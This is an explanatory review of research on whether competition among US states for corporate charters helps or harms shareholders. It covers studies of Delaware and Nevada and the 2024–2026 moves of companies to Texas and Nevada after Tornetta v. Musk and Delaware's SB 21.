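In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, Daines (2001) avoided the problem of timing by comparing companies' Tobin's Q. Between 1981 and 1996, Delaware companies had a Q about 5% higher than companies incorporated elsewhere, after controls for size, industry, profitability, investment opportunities and managers' shareholdings. They were also more likely to receive a takeover bid. Daines thought this might explain the higher Q, since bidders usually pay more than the market price.

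The premium varied widely from year to year. Bebchuk and colleagues broke down his results by year and found premiums of 12% in 1986, 5% in 1987, 4% in 1991 and 12% in 1992. The two smaller figures were not statistically significant. Investors probably changed their minds about the kinds of company that tend to choose Delaware, since Delaware law can't have tripled in value between 1991 and 1992.

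Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, refined the method and extended it to 2002. He found that small Delaware companies were worth more than small companies elsewhere from 1991 to 1996, but not afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed no Delaware premium in any year. An earlier version of the paper (Subramanian 2002) put the premium for 1991 to 1996 at 2–3%. He suggested, among other explanations, that the premium disappeared because Delaware law had by then made it clearer that boards could refuse a takeover bid, which made it more like the law of other states.

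Later studies have mixed results. *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (2017) covers 16 years and again finds higher values for Delaware companies. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* (Eldar, 2017) finds a premium at large Delaware companies as well as small ones. But *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) reports that investors demand a higher return from companies that incorporate outside their home state, including in Delaware, which implies a lower value. The true effect is probably small, since a change of sample or controls can reverse the result.

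The main problem is that companies choose their state, and more data wouldn't solve it. If moving to Delaware added 5% to a company's value, a company that stayed away would be passing up that gain. Perhaps its managers are less able, or its lawyers don't know Delaware law. Whatever the reason, it could also explain why the company is worth less. Bebchuk and colleagues cite a study in which the usual financial data explained only 13% of the choice between Delaware and another state, so Daines's controls may well have missed something important.

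Selection can also hide a real benefit. As Romano notes, if every company picks the state that suits it best, researchers may find no difference in value between Delaware companies and others, even though each company could lose value by switching.

Even a real Delaware premium would not settle the argument between Cary and Winter. The firm in the earlier example is worth 100 under strict law and 96 under lax law. Suppose competition has pushed every state into lax law, but Delaware's better courts make the firm worth 97 there. Moving to Delaware then raises the share price by about 1%, much as the event studies found, yet shareholders in every state are worse off than under strict law. Bebchuk and colleagues make this argument against the whole line of research. Comparisons between states cannot easily answer it, because all the states take part in the same competition.

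### Nevada

Nevada provides a sharper test because its law differs greatly from Delaware's on something managers care about, their own liability. Since 2001, Nevada's default rule has been that directors and officers owe damages for breaching their duties only if the breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Delaware doesn't let a company exempt its directors from liability for disloyalty. If managers pick lax law for their own benefit, it should show in the value of Nevada companies.

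Barzuza (2012) argued that some companies choose Nevada so that insiders can extract private benefits, and that the companies most in need of legal oversight may be the most likely to go there. She and David Smith then counted accounting restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. Nevada companies restated significantly more often than others, even compared with similar Delaware companies. Yet they did not have a significantly lower Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the replacement cost of its assets, than companies in other states. The restatements could result from managers taking advantage of weak law, or from small companies being unable to afford good financial controls. Romano considered the question unresolved in 2014.

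Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of the 2001 law. They measured how Nevada companies changed after the law and subtracted the change at similar companies elsewhere. They found that Nevada companies lost value, especially those whose investors had the least protection. They also found weaker operating performance and more restatements caused by errors.

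Eldar disputes this result. Before 2001, Nevada companies could already write the same exemption into their charters. He read the charters of 106 of them and found that 80 had exempted directors and 71 had exempted officers, so the law changed the rules for only about a third. He found no sign that share prices fell as the bill moved through the legislature. He also criticises Donelson and Yust for using only 132 companies and leaving out any that had moved into or out of Nevada. When he repeated their comparison with 204 companies, the loss was trivial and not statistically significant.

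Eldar's valuation study covers 9,917 companies between 1995 and 2013, of which 697 were incorporated in Nevada. The median Q was 1.93 in Nevada and 1.63 in Delaware. This comparison overstates Nevada's advantage, because its median company had only $17 million in assets, against $212 million in Delaware, and dividing by very small assets inflates Q. Eldar therefore matched companies of similar size and, in some versions, similar ownership and industry. Those that had chosen Nevada were worth between 7.3% and 16.8% more than their matches. For the average company in the sample, including those that had chosen other states, he estimated that Nevada law would have had no effect or a negative one.

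Both estimates could be right. A small company with little cash may gain from a law that discourages lawsuits, while a large one with many outside investors would lose more from weaker discipline. Eldar studied a usable sample of 72 to 76 moves to Nevada and found abnormal returns that were mostly positive but seldom statistically significant. He acknowledges that selection may affect his valuation results. He makes a reasonable case that Nevada law did not harm the companies that chose it, but we can infer little from this about shareholders who come under laxer law without asking for it.

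*What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?* (Bennett, Stulz and Wang, 2026) examines a 2017 change in Nevada law. Nevada's courts had often followed Delaware precedents despite the state's laxer statute. The legislature moved to end that practice and made explicit that directors need not put shareholders first. The study compares 151 Nevada companies with 3,041 others over the two years before and the two years after the change, excluding any that moved into or out of Nevada. Tobin's Q fell by 4.2% at the Nevada companies relative to the rest. The loss was almost twice as large at bigger companies, but smaller ones lost value too. Chief executives' pay rose relative to that of their peers, and investors reacted less favorably to the companies' acquisitions.

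These shareholders faced Bebchuk's midstream problem. Eldar's companies had mostly chosen Nevada law as it stood, which may be why he found no harm.

The share-price evidence in the same study is weaker than the evidence from Tobin's Q. Bennett and colleagues found an abnormal return of between −1.21% and −1.55%, but only when the law took effect on 1 October 2017. Both chambers had passed it unanimously by early June, and the governor had signed it a week later, so investors had no obvious news about it in October. There was also a mass shooting in Las Vegas on the night of 1 October, and shares in some casino companies, which are unusually common among Nevada corporations, fell the next morning. The fall in Tobin's Q remains when casino companies are excluded.

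According to *Nevada v. Delaware* (2026), Nevada has extended its exemption to controlling shareholders, and Texas now lets companies opt in to a version of the exemption for managers.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments and the recent moves

In March 2025 Delaware made it easier for controlling shareholders to do business with their own companies without close court scrutiny. Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, measured the share-price reaction from 18 February, the first trading day after the bill became public. They compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest incorporated elsewhere. The Delaware companies' shares did 1.4% worse, a loss the researchers estimated at roughly $700 billion.

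The losses were larger where a powerful shareholder could use the new rules. Delaware companies with a voting block above 15% did 1.5% worse than other Delaware companies, according to Khoo and Tallarita, and dual-class companies did 2.3% worse than those with a single class of shares.

Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff (2025), two economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates, studied share returns from SB21's introduction until the governor signed it on 26 March. Their paper, *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?*, found no difference between the returns of Delaware companies in the S&P 500 and those of the index's other members. Dual-class companies did no worse than the rest.

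Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff describe their test as simple, and it has no controls for company size or industry. It also covers 27 trading days. Random share movements build up roughly with the square root of the number of days, so a window that long contains about three times as much noise as one of three days, which could easily hide a loss of 1.4%. But they also looked at the main legislative dates separately, and Delaware companies did worse on some and better on others.

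Khoo and Tallarita's study has the stronger design, but there are reasons to doubt its headline figure of $700 billion. All its Delaware companies were exposed to the event on the same day, so a thousand share prices provide much less independent evidence than they seem to. Any other news that hurt the kinds of company Delaware attracts could look like a reaction to the bill. The figure also depends heavily on the largest companies, where Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff saw no loss. The differences among Delaware companies are more persuasive, because the losses were concentrated where the bill's critics had expected them. But many dual-class companies are technology firms, whose shares tend to move together anyway.

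Court rulings are harder to study. In the *Match* case of 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the stricter rules that the 2025 amendments later relaxed. Khoo and Tallarita found little or no reaction in share prices and concluded that investors were comfortable with those rules. But investors may instead have expected the ruling, or expected the legislature to undo it. Romano leaves studies of court opinions out of her review for much the same reasons. The 2024 ruling that cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla is hard to study for a further reason. Removing a huge grant of share options directly changes the value of everyone else's shares, whatever investors think of Delaware law.

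SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) provides an early estimate for the recent moves to Texas and Nevada. Across 47 companies, the average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was −0.22%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With so few companies, the test could reliably detect only an average effect of about 1.1% or more in either direction. The true average probably lies between about −1.1% and +0.6%, which would rule out a gain as large as the 1.28% in Romano's review, but not a modest benefit or harm.

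The count is also provisional, because its compilers still had to check about 30 of the announcement dates. The averages of −1.11% for moves to Texas and −1.66% for moves to Nevada are hard to reconcile with the overall average of −0.22%, because those moves account for 44 of the 47 companies.

Using the wrong date can badly distort an estimate of how a reincorporation proposal affects a company's share price. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative at first recorded a 37% fall for Sonoma Pharmaceuticals on 24 April 2026, the day the company announced a sale of new shares at a steep discount. Sonoma filed its reincorporation proposal on 27 April, when its shares fell 2.6%.

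### Costs that share prices miss

All of these studies measure value to shareholders. In the earlier example, a rule earns a firm 2 and costs outsiders 20. An event study of that rule would show a gain of 2%, and better data would not reveal the cost to outsiders.

A loss for shareholders does not mean that somebody else has gained. Nevada's 2017 law expressly allowed directors to consider employees, customers and the wider community, so Tobin's Q might have fallen because companies treated those groups better. Bennett and colleagues checked this against commercial ratings of companies' environmental and social performance, and found that the ratings of Nevada companies got worse. Such ratings are a crude measure of how a company treats people, but they do not support the hope that directors will look after the public once the law stops requiring them to put shareholders first.

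## Studies of where companies incorporate and how hard states compete

Cary and Winter disagreed about where the race between states was heading, but both believed there was one. To test that belief, researchers have to count where companies incorporate and look at what states do to attract them, because share prices can't settle the question. Surprisingly few had done so before 2002, when two pairs of legal scholars concluded, for different reasons, that Delaware had almost no rivals.

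### At home or in Delaware

Bebchuk and Cohen (2003), in *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate*, counted the charters of listed companies, and Bebchuk and Hamdani (2002), in *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk*, built their argument on the results. Leaving out financial firms, 6,530 listed companies had both their headquarters and their charter in the United States at the end of 1999. Delaware had chartered 58% of them, which suggests that other states were competing for the remaining 42%. But 2,137 companies, about a third of the total, had simply incorporated in their home state. The other 4,393 had gone elsewhere, mostly to Delaware:

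| State chosen by companies that left home | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 3,744 | 85.2% |
| Nevada | 172 | 3.9% |
| New York | 85 | 1.9% |
| Colorado | 58 | 1.3% |
| New Jersey | 31 | 0.7% |
| All others | 303 | 6.9% |

Nine in ten companies were therefore incorporated either in their home state or in Delaware. Of the 1,254 companies with headquarters in California, only 273 were incorporated there. Only ten companies based in other states had incorporated in California.

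Bebchuk and Hamdani concluded that a company effectively chose between incorporating in Delaware and in its home state, where it had its headquarters. On their account, the fifty states and the District of Columbia were fifty-one local markets rather than competitors in one national market. The location of a company's headquarters shouldn't matter if companies choose a state purely for its corporate law.

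Companies may incorporate in their home state to save on franchise tax and out-of-state lawyers, or because their local law firm would lose work if they incorporated elsewhere. Some may hope for favours from the state. Large companies in small states are especially likely to stay, perhaps because they have more influence there.

Bebchuk and Cohen also found that states that protected managers from takeovers kept more of their local companies. They estimated that a state with all the standard anti-takeover statutes kept 49%, against 23% for a state with none. Cary would have expected this, but later studies found otherwise. Kahan found no significant effect on companies going public once he controlled for the quality of a state's courts and the flexibility of its law, and Eldar and Magnolfi found that listed companies tended to avoid states with strong anti-takeover laws. Causation may also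 run the other way, since legislatures often passed these statutes at the request of companies that were already there.

Delaware's lead was growing. It had 50% of the companies that went public before 1991 and 68% of those that went public between 1996 and 2000. But the newer companies were also more likely to incorporate outside their home states. If Delaware had kept the same share of companies that incorporated out of state, its overall share would still have risen to about 60%. More than half of the increase therefore came from more companies incorporating out of state, rather than from Delaware attracting a larger share of those that did.

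### Why no small state challenged Delaware

Delaware collected about $600 million in franchise tax in 2001, or $3,000 for each household of four. For decades it had usually spent less than 3% of this revenue on running its chartering business. Profits like that normally attract competitors. South Dakota has slightly fewer people than Delaware, and $600 million would have replaced 61% of its taxes.

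Bebchuk and Hamdani explain why such a state wouldn't try. Suppose South Dakota had copied Delaware's statute and charged half the tax. Delaware's tax was capped at $150,000 at the time, so even the largest company would have saved only $75,000 a year by moving, and it would have lost access to Delaware's judges and precedents. If South Dakota had written a better statute instead, Delaware could have copied it while companies were still arranging shareholder votes on the move, and South Dakota would have borne the expense of improving Delaware's law. Even if South Dakota had won many companies, the two states would probably have cut their prices until neither made much money.

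Only a board can propose moving a company's incorporation to another state, so a statute that was much better for shareholders but worse for managers would also have attracted few existing companies.

On this account Delaware was on a "leisurely walk", a phrase Bebchuk and Hamdani took from Winter. Delaware would lose companies if its law became bad enough, but it could serve shareholders somewhat badly without much risk of losing them. This undermines Easterbrook and Fischel's presumption that competition produces efficient law. It also weakens the simplest version of Cary's argument, because a state with no close rival is under little pressure to make its law worse.

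### What a rival could have earned

Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, agreed that states other than Delaware were hardly competing. They calculated what each state would collect from a listed company with 100 million authorised shares and $600 million in assets. If the company did no business in the state, only Delaware and Georgia would earn more than $1,000 a year by chartering it. If it did some business there, only Delaware would gain more than $20, because the other states charged companies chartered elsewhere about the same.

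Nevada, supposedly Delaware's main competitor, earned about $26,200 a year from competing for charters. It had chartered about 200 listed companies with headquarters in other states, and each paid a yearly fee of $85. The rest came from fees paid by companies going public.

Lawyers had more to gain. Kahan and Kamar estimated that Delaware's position brought its lawyers an extra $227 million in revenue in 2001. Lawyers elsewhere might therefore earn about $4.5 million for each percentage point of the market their state won. Most of that would only pay for time and staff they could have used on other work, so they had a reason to lobby for cheap improvements to the law but hardly for an expensive campaign.

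No other state copied Delaware's Court of Chancery, though it cost Delaware only about $2 million a year. States that wanted charters presumably would have done so. New York set up special divisions for commercial cases in 1992, and several states followed, but these courts were meant to reduce delays. They kept juries and mostly heard ordinary business disputes.

The history of takeover statutes also suggests that states had aims other than selling charters. The early statutes, mostly from the 1970s, protected local companies wherever they were incorporated. That makes sense for a legislature trying to save local headquarters, but a state trying to sell charters would have protected only companies incorporated there. States adopted that limit only after the US Supreme Court struck down the broader statutes.

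Kahan and Kamar thought Delaware's advantages explained only part of this inactivity. A state could have copied Delaware's code, hired a respected judge and charged less, and even modest success would have covered the cost. Politics was the larger obstacle. In Pennsylvania, unions and public interest lawyers defeated a plan for a chancery court without juries. In New York, unions preserved a rule that makes a company's ten largest shareholders personally liable for unpaid wages, although many people blamed it for driving companies away. After *Van Gorkom*, forty states followed Delaware within two years in letting companies limit directors' liability. Illinois took seven years, even though the company in that case and all its directors were from Illinois.

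Kahan and Kamar expect Delaware law to protect shareholders better than other states' law, though not as well as it would if those states competed for charters. Where a state isn't seeking charters, local managers lobby for the laws they want, and shareholders, who mostly live elsewhere, have little influence. Such a state will favour managers more than Delaware does, because Delaware has to worry about investors rejecting its law. But Delaware only needs to offer investors something better than these other states do. Better protection for shareholders could explain the higher value that Daines found for Delaware companies.

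### Keeping local companies

Romano replied that Kahan and Kamar had defined competition too narrowly. She thinks most states compete defensively, trying to keep local companies rather than attract them from elsewhere. Local lawyers draft most of the legislation because they want an up-to-date statute to offer their clients, and legislators only have to pass it. A decent local statute with low fees can be enough for a company that expects few lawsuits. Atlantis Plastics moved from Delaware to Florida in 1994, telling its shareholders that Delaware's legal advantages weren't worth the franchise tax.

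Part of Romano's evidence that states compete for charters is the way new corporate laws spread. A few states adopt a provision, then many, then the last few, as happens with new technology in competitive industries. Kahan and Kamar point out that highway and abortion laws spread in the same way. Romano answers that states also compete for residents by offering better public services, which explains the spread of school laws better than that of abortion laws.

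Her evidence on company moves is stronger. Companies tended to leave states that were slow to update their corporate law, and a 2004 study by Moodie found that states slow to limit directors' liability lost more companies to Delaware. But according to Kahan and Kamar's figures, a state that loses companies this way loses almost no tax revenue, so the argument depends on how much lawyers stand to gain. Romano notes from their data that Delaware lawyers earned about 50% more than one would expect from the state's income and population. That is a large incentive, but Delaware charters more than half of the country's listed companies, and lawyers in a state with 3% of them could hope for much less.

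Romano also argues that the possibility of a new competitor may be enough to keep Delaware responsive. This is hard to reconcile with Delaware's profits. If another state could easily have entered the market, Delaware couldn't have kept charging more than thirty times its costs. Romano makes a stronger point when she says that Bebchuk and Hamdani never explain what pattern of incorporations a competitive market would produce. The number of companies incorporated in their home states doesn't by itself show whether those states worked to keep them.

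Much of this dispute is about what counts as competition. All sides agree that Delaware works hard to attract charters and that other states take some inexpensive steps. In 1999 Delaware faced some competition from each company's home state, but very little from other states for companies that had decided to incorporate outside their home state.

### Washington as the rival

Mark Roe, a Harvard law professor, thinks these counts leave out Delaware's most important competitor, the federal government, which can override any part of the state's corporate law. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that when an issue becomes important enough, federal authorities take it over or threaten to, so Delaware keeps only the law they tolerate. Verret (2016), in *Ending the Specter of a Federal Corporate Law*, quotes Roe's list of such issues, including mergers in the early twentieth century,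 securities disclosure in the 1930s and takeover bids in the 1960s.

This threat works even if Congress would replace only part of state corporate law. In his *Francis G. Pileggi Distinguished Lecture in Law*, Roe (2007) considered full replacement quite unlikely, but thought the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had shown that Congress could well take over a substantial part. The threat also restrains lobbyists. Roe (2005) argues in *Delaware's Politics* that groups strong enough to dominate Delaware's lawmaking don't take everything they could get, because a lopsided result might provoke federal intervention.

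If Roe is right, examining Delaware law can't settle the argument between Cary and Winter. Law that is good for shareholders might result from competition with other states or from fear of Congress. Law that is bad for them might also have either cause, since Delaware might have feared that Congress would punish it for passing anything better.

Romano objects that no evidence could count against this theory, because it can explain any change in Delaware's law as yielding to the federal government, and the lack of change as a sign that the federal government is satisfied. She also re-examined two of Roe's examples.

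Romano listened to tapes of the legislature's hearings on Delaware's 1988 takeover statute and found that eight of the fifteen witnesses for the bill warned that companies would leave for states that already had such statutes. At the hearings, only the bill's opponents raised the possibility of federal intervention. They included a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market. Delaware passed the bill anyway. But when it reached the House floor, Gilchrist Sparks, who chaired the group of lawyers that had drafted it, said that Washington might step in if Delaware's law looked unbalanced. Romano treats this as one remark against two days of testimony. It deserves more weight because Sparks was explaining why the bill was mild, while most of the witnesses were explaining why Delaware needed a bill at all.

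The episode also complicates the claim that Delaware had no rivals. Other states had passed their takeover statutes mainly to protect local employers, yet Delaware's legislators worried about losing companies to those states, so a state can put pressure on Delaware without trying to. In this case the pressure favoured managers, while the federal officials who expressed a view opposed the bill.

Roe's other example was going-private deals, in which a company's managers or controlling shareholder buy out its public shareholders. In his account, Delaware's courts tightened their rules after the SEC had made its disapproval clear. Romano's chronology makes this less convincing. In March 1977 the US Supreme Court left the fairness of such deals to the states. In September Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in *Singer v. Magnavox* that the deals needed a genuine business purpose. The SEC proposed disclosure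 rules in November and adopted them in 1979. In 1983 Delaware dropped the business purpose test, although the SEC still required companies to disclose their purpose, and Congress did nothing. Roe could reply that the Delaware judges acted early to head off the SEC, but replies like this make his theory hard to test.

Kahan and Edward Rock take the more plausible middle position that federal intervention is a serious threat mainly when politicians can win popular support by attacking corporate law, as they could after Enron. They think Congress is too slow and busy to intervene at other times, as long as managers and investors are both reasonably satisfied. Verret adds that federal power may protect Delaware from other states. A state could compete by having arbitrators settle shareholder disputes, which would make Delaware's judges less of an advantage, but at the time he wrote, the SEC discouraged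 companies from going public on such terms.

### Comparing the rules

Counting charters can show whether Delaware has rivals, and for which companies, but not whether its law is good. Robert Anderson found that a private company's choice of law firm is one of the most important influences on where it incorporates. Firms with national practices tend to recommend Delaware, while local firms tend to recommend their own state. Broughman, Fried and Ibrahim found that start-ups backed by venture capital were more likely to choose Delaware when they had more investors from other states, apparently because those investors already knew Delaware law. A state could therefore attract such companies with mediocre rules if those rules were widely known.

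In *Going Private Transactions* (2004), Jason Quintana, then a law student at Columbia, examined the rules that states apply to going-private deals. Quintana chose these deals because the buyers have an obvious conflict of interest and can use several legal routes. A race to the bottom should produce rules that make such deals easy for insiders, while a race to the top should produce rules that protect the shareholders being bought out. Quintana compared the procedures, substantive rules, court oversight and remedies in Delaware and other states, and concluded that Delaware was leading a race to the bottom.

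Delaware law at the time had an odd gap. A controlling shareholder who bought out the others through a merger had to meet a demanding fairness test, but could largely avoid it by making an offer directly to them instead. The Court of Chancery had set conditions for such offers in *In re Pure Resources* (2002). Investors seem to have little reason to want their protection to depend on the form of the deal.

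But a rule that favours insiders isn't necessarily the result of competition. Quintana assumed that states compete, which Kahan and Kamar had just disputed. By their account, a state that ignored charters might favour insiders even more. The conclusion also depends on knowing which rule is best. A strict test can protect shareholders from a low price, but it can also discourage offers they would have wanted. Kahan makes the same criticism of Cary's reading of Delaware's cases.

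Cheffins, Bank and Wells tried to reduce the role of judgement by scoring shareholders' rights from 1899 onwards in Delaware, Illinois and the Model Business Corporation Act, a template written by a committee of the American Bar Association. On two of their three indexes, rights declined modestly in all three, and on the other index the trend was mixed. If competition had driven the decline, one might expect rights to have fallen faster in Delaware than in Illinois, which hardly competed. Kahan takes the similar trends as a possible sign that competition wasn't the cause. But the trends would also be similar if Illinois had copied Delaware to keep its local companies, as Romano's theory suggests.

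### Smaller competitors

When Kahan returned to the subject in 2023, Delaware still had about half of all listed companies. Nevada had 6–7% of listed companies incorporated outside their home state, up from about 4% in 1999. It had raised its maximum annual tax from $85 to $11,100 in 2003. At the new maximum, the 200 out-of-state companies that Kahan and Kamar had counted would pay $2.2 million a year instead of $17,000. Maryland specialized in investment funds, and Wyoming was trying to attract cryptocurrency businesses. But few listed companies changed their state of incorporation. Eldar and Magnolfi counted 607 reincorporations between 1995 and 2013, or about 32 a year.

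Nevada's success is hard to reconcile with Bebchuk and Hamdani's argument that a challenger would fail because Delaware could copy anything that worked. Kahan answers that companies want different laws. Managers who own few shares want protection from takeovers, while controlling shareholders want to be hard to sue when they do business with their own companies. A state can write its law to suit one group, and Delaware can't copy every such law without putting off other companies and their investors.

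The two explanations for Delaware's dominance also lead to different forecasts. If economic barriers protect Delaware, its position should last until the market changes substantially. If politics has held other states back, a new competitor could appear whenever local politics shifts. Kahan and Kamar wrote in 2002 that it was "entirely plausible" that a governor would one day rewrite a state's corporate law, set up a specialised court and compete for some of Delaware's profits. Texas has attempted roughly this since 2024.

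## Delaware, Texas and Nevada since 2024

The Texas legislature created a specialised business court in 2023, and it opened in September 2024. Texas was therefore preparing to compete before Delaware gave companies much reason to leave. Between January and April 2024, Delaware's judges decided several cases that alarmed founders and controlling shareholders. Companies began to leave, and the press called the departures DExit.

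### Elon Musk's pay

In January 2018 Tesla's board offered Musk, the chief executive, stock options in twelve instalments, each covering 1% of the company's shares. Musk would earn one each time Tesla's market value rose by another $50 billion and the company met a target for revenue or profit. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother approved the plan with 73% of the votes. It could pay up to $55.8 billion and was about 250 times the size of the median plan at comparable companies. By January 2023 Musk had earned all of it.

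Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, had meanwhile brought a derivative suit. The business judgment rule normally protects directors when they set a chief executive's pay, but when a company deals with its controlling shareholder, Delaware courts apply a stricter test called entire fairness, under which the defendants must prove that both the process and the price were fair. The case therefore depended on whether Musk, with 21.9% of the votes, controlled Tesla.

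On 30 January 2024, Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, held in *Tornetta v. Musk* that Musk controlled Tesla, at least for this transaction (McCormick, 2024). He was its founder, chief executive and chairman, and he had close ties to the people who were supposed to bargain with him. One director had known him for 15 years, another regularly went on holiday with his family, and the company's general counsel had been his divorce lawyer. The shareholders' vote could have shifted the burden of proof to Tornetta, but Tesla had wrongly described key directors as independent, so the vote wasn't informed. On price, McCormick asked whether Tesla had needed the plan at all, since Musk's existing stake already earned him more than $10 billion for every $50 billion of growth and he had no intention of leaving. She rescinded the whole plan.

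Within two days Musk announced that Tesla would hold a vote on moving to Texas. The board gave the question to a committee that soon had only one member. After eight weeks she recommended the move and a second vote on the old pay plan, and advised making each conditional on approval by a majority of disinterested shareholders. Both passed in June 2024, and Tesla became a Texas corporation. In December, McCormick refused to change her ruling in response to the pay vote.

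The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's options on 19 December 2025, in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025). Rescission is supposed to return both sides to where they started. According to *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, a commentary by the law firm Katten, the justices thought this was impossible because neither Musk's six years of work nor the shareholders' gains from it could be returned. The court awarded nominal damages of one dollar and cut the fee for Tornetta's lawyers from $345 million to about $54.5 million.

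According to O'Connell (2025), in *Current Month (December 2025)*, the justices had "varying views" on whether the defendants were liable, and they didn't resolve the point. Delaware's highest court therefore never decided whether a shareholder with about a fifth of the votes can be a controller, though the legislature had already settled that question for future cases.

### The freedom to leave

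In 2023 the boards of TripAdvisor and its parent company proposed moving both companies from Delaware to Nevada. The proposal would have failed without the controlling shareholder's votes, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Corporate Conversion out of Delaware Under Blue Skies* (2025). Minority shareholders sued.

In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery applied the entire fairness standard. According to *Delaware Departures* (2025), he reasoned that the move was meant to reduce the risk of lawsuits against the people running the company. This gave the controller a benefit that the minority shareholders didn't share, because they lost some of their rights to sue.

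If this ruling had stood, a controlled company that wanted to leave Delaware for a more lenient state would often have had to prove in a Delaware court that the move was fair. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed it on 4 February 2025 and applied the business judgment rule. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court* (2025), the decisive reason was that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged any existing or threatened litigation that the move would help the defendants escape. The court considered protection from hypothetical future suits too speculative to count as a benefit.

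The decision leaves minority shareholders exposed to Bebchuk's midstream problem. But a state that required companies to justify leaving would have deterred founders from incorporating there. Romano's account of Delaware's success depends on companies being able to punish the state by leaving.

### What Senate Bill 21 changed

Delaware's legislators introduced Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) on 17 February 2025, thirteen days after the TripAdvisor ruling and a week after the software company Dropbox filed its plan to leave for Nevada. The House gave the bill final approval on 25 March. Many observers saw it as an attempt to keep companies that were thinking of leaving, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

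Suppose a founder holds 55% of a company's votes and wants to sell it another business that the founder owns. The other shareholders will worry that the company is overpaying. Under the *Match* decision of April 2024, the founder could avoid the fairness test only by using two safeguards together. A committee of independent directors had to negotiate the deal, with the power to refuse it, and a majority of the other shareholders had to approve it. SB 21 changed the rules as follows:

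1. Either safeguard is now enough. If a properly informed committee approves the deal in good faith, or the other shareholders approve it in an informed vote, a court can neither block it nor award damages.
2. If the founder wants to buy out the public shareholders and take the company private, the deal still needs both safeguards.
3. A founder who skips the safeguards can still defend the deal by proving that it was fair.
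4. Fewer shareholders count as controllers. A controller must have a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with as much power over the company as a majority owner would have.
5. If the board of a listed company has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, the court presumes that the director has no stake in a deal to which they aren't a party. A plaintiff needs substantial and specific facts to overcome this.
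6. Controllers no longer owe damages for breaching the duty of care.

Musk held 21.9% of the votes, so he would not have been a controller under this definition. A court could still have examined whether the directors were independent and whether the shareholders knew what they were voting for, but it could not have started from the finding that he controlled Tesla.

The bill also limited shareholders' access to company records. Shareholders who suspect a bad deal often ask for records before they sue, because a court will dismiss a complaint that lacks specific facts. Delaware judges had sometimes ordered companies to hand over directors' emails. SB 21 restricts most requests to a list of formal documents, including board minutes, the papers directors received for their decisions and three years of annual accounts. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the documents they want "with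 reasonable particularity". To get anything more, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular record is essential. If the company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

In the founder's case, the minutes might show that the committee met four times, but they wouldn't show that the founder had texted its chair before each meeting. The easier route to approval means a shareholder now needs better evidence to challenge a committee, and the limits on records leave fewer ways to get it.

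A shareholder suing over a deal at the energy company Clearway challenged the law under Delaware's constitution. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, decided on 27 February 2026, the state's Supreme Court held that the new protections did not unlawfully take away the Court of Chancery's power to do equity, and that the legislature could apply them to deals made before the law passed (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). The decision was unanimous (Klehr Harrison, *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144*, 2026). It covered sections 1 and 3 of the bill (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026), so it did not cover the limits on records in section 2.

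SB 21 was the second time in a year that Delaware's legislature had overridden its judges. Verstein recounts in *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* that the Court of Chancery restricted contracts letting a founder veto a board's decisions in February 2024, and that legislators overturned the ruling within months. Such speed is hard to explain unless Delaware believed it had rivals. Bebchuk and Hamdani had predicted that Delaware would react to a challenger before many companies could leave, and it did. But the legislators gave way to founders and controllers, who could move their companies elsewhere, and Khoo and Tallarita's share-price evidence suggests that other shareholders lost some value as a result.

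### What Texas and Nevada offered

Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, signed Senate Bill 29 on 14 May 2025, adding the business judgment rule to the state's code for listed companies. A shareholder who sues a director must overcome the presumption that the director acted in good faith and on an informed basis, and then prove that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. In Delaware, a director can owe damages for disloyalty alone.

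The law also lets a listed company require shareholders to own a minimum stake of up to 3% of its shares, alone or as a group, before they bring a derivative suit. In Delaware a single share is enough. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion, while Tornetta's nine shares would be worth a few thousand dollars. The shareholders who could meet the threshold there are mainly founders and giant index funds, which rarely bring such suits. Tesla adopted the 3% threshold within days of the law's passage. In November 2025 its shareholders approved a new pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion, as Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Elon Musk's 2018 Tesla Incentive Package* reports. A shareholder with a holding like Tornetta's could challenge that package in a derivative suit only by joining with others who own most of the required 3%.

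Texas limited shareholders' access to company records more than Delaware did in some respects. Its law generally excludes emails, text messages and social media posts from inspection unless they themselves carry out a corporate action, and a listed company can refuse a request from a shareholder who is already suing it. A companion law, Senate Bill 1057, lets listed companies with a Texas head office or a Texas stock exchange listing restrict who may put a proposal to the annual meeting. At companies that do so, shareholders must own $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes, have held it for six months and canvass holders of at least 67% of the votes.

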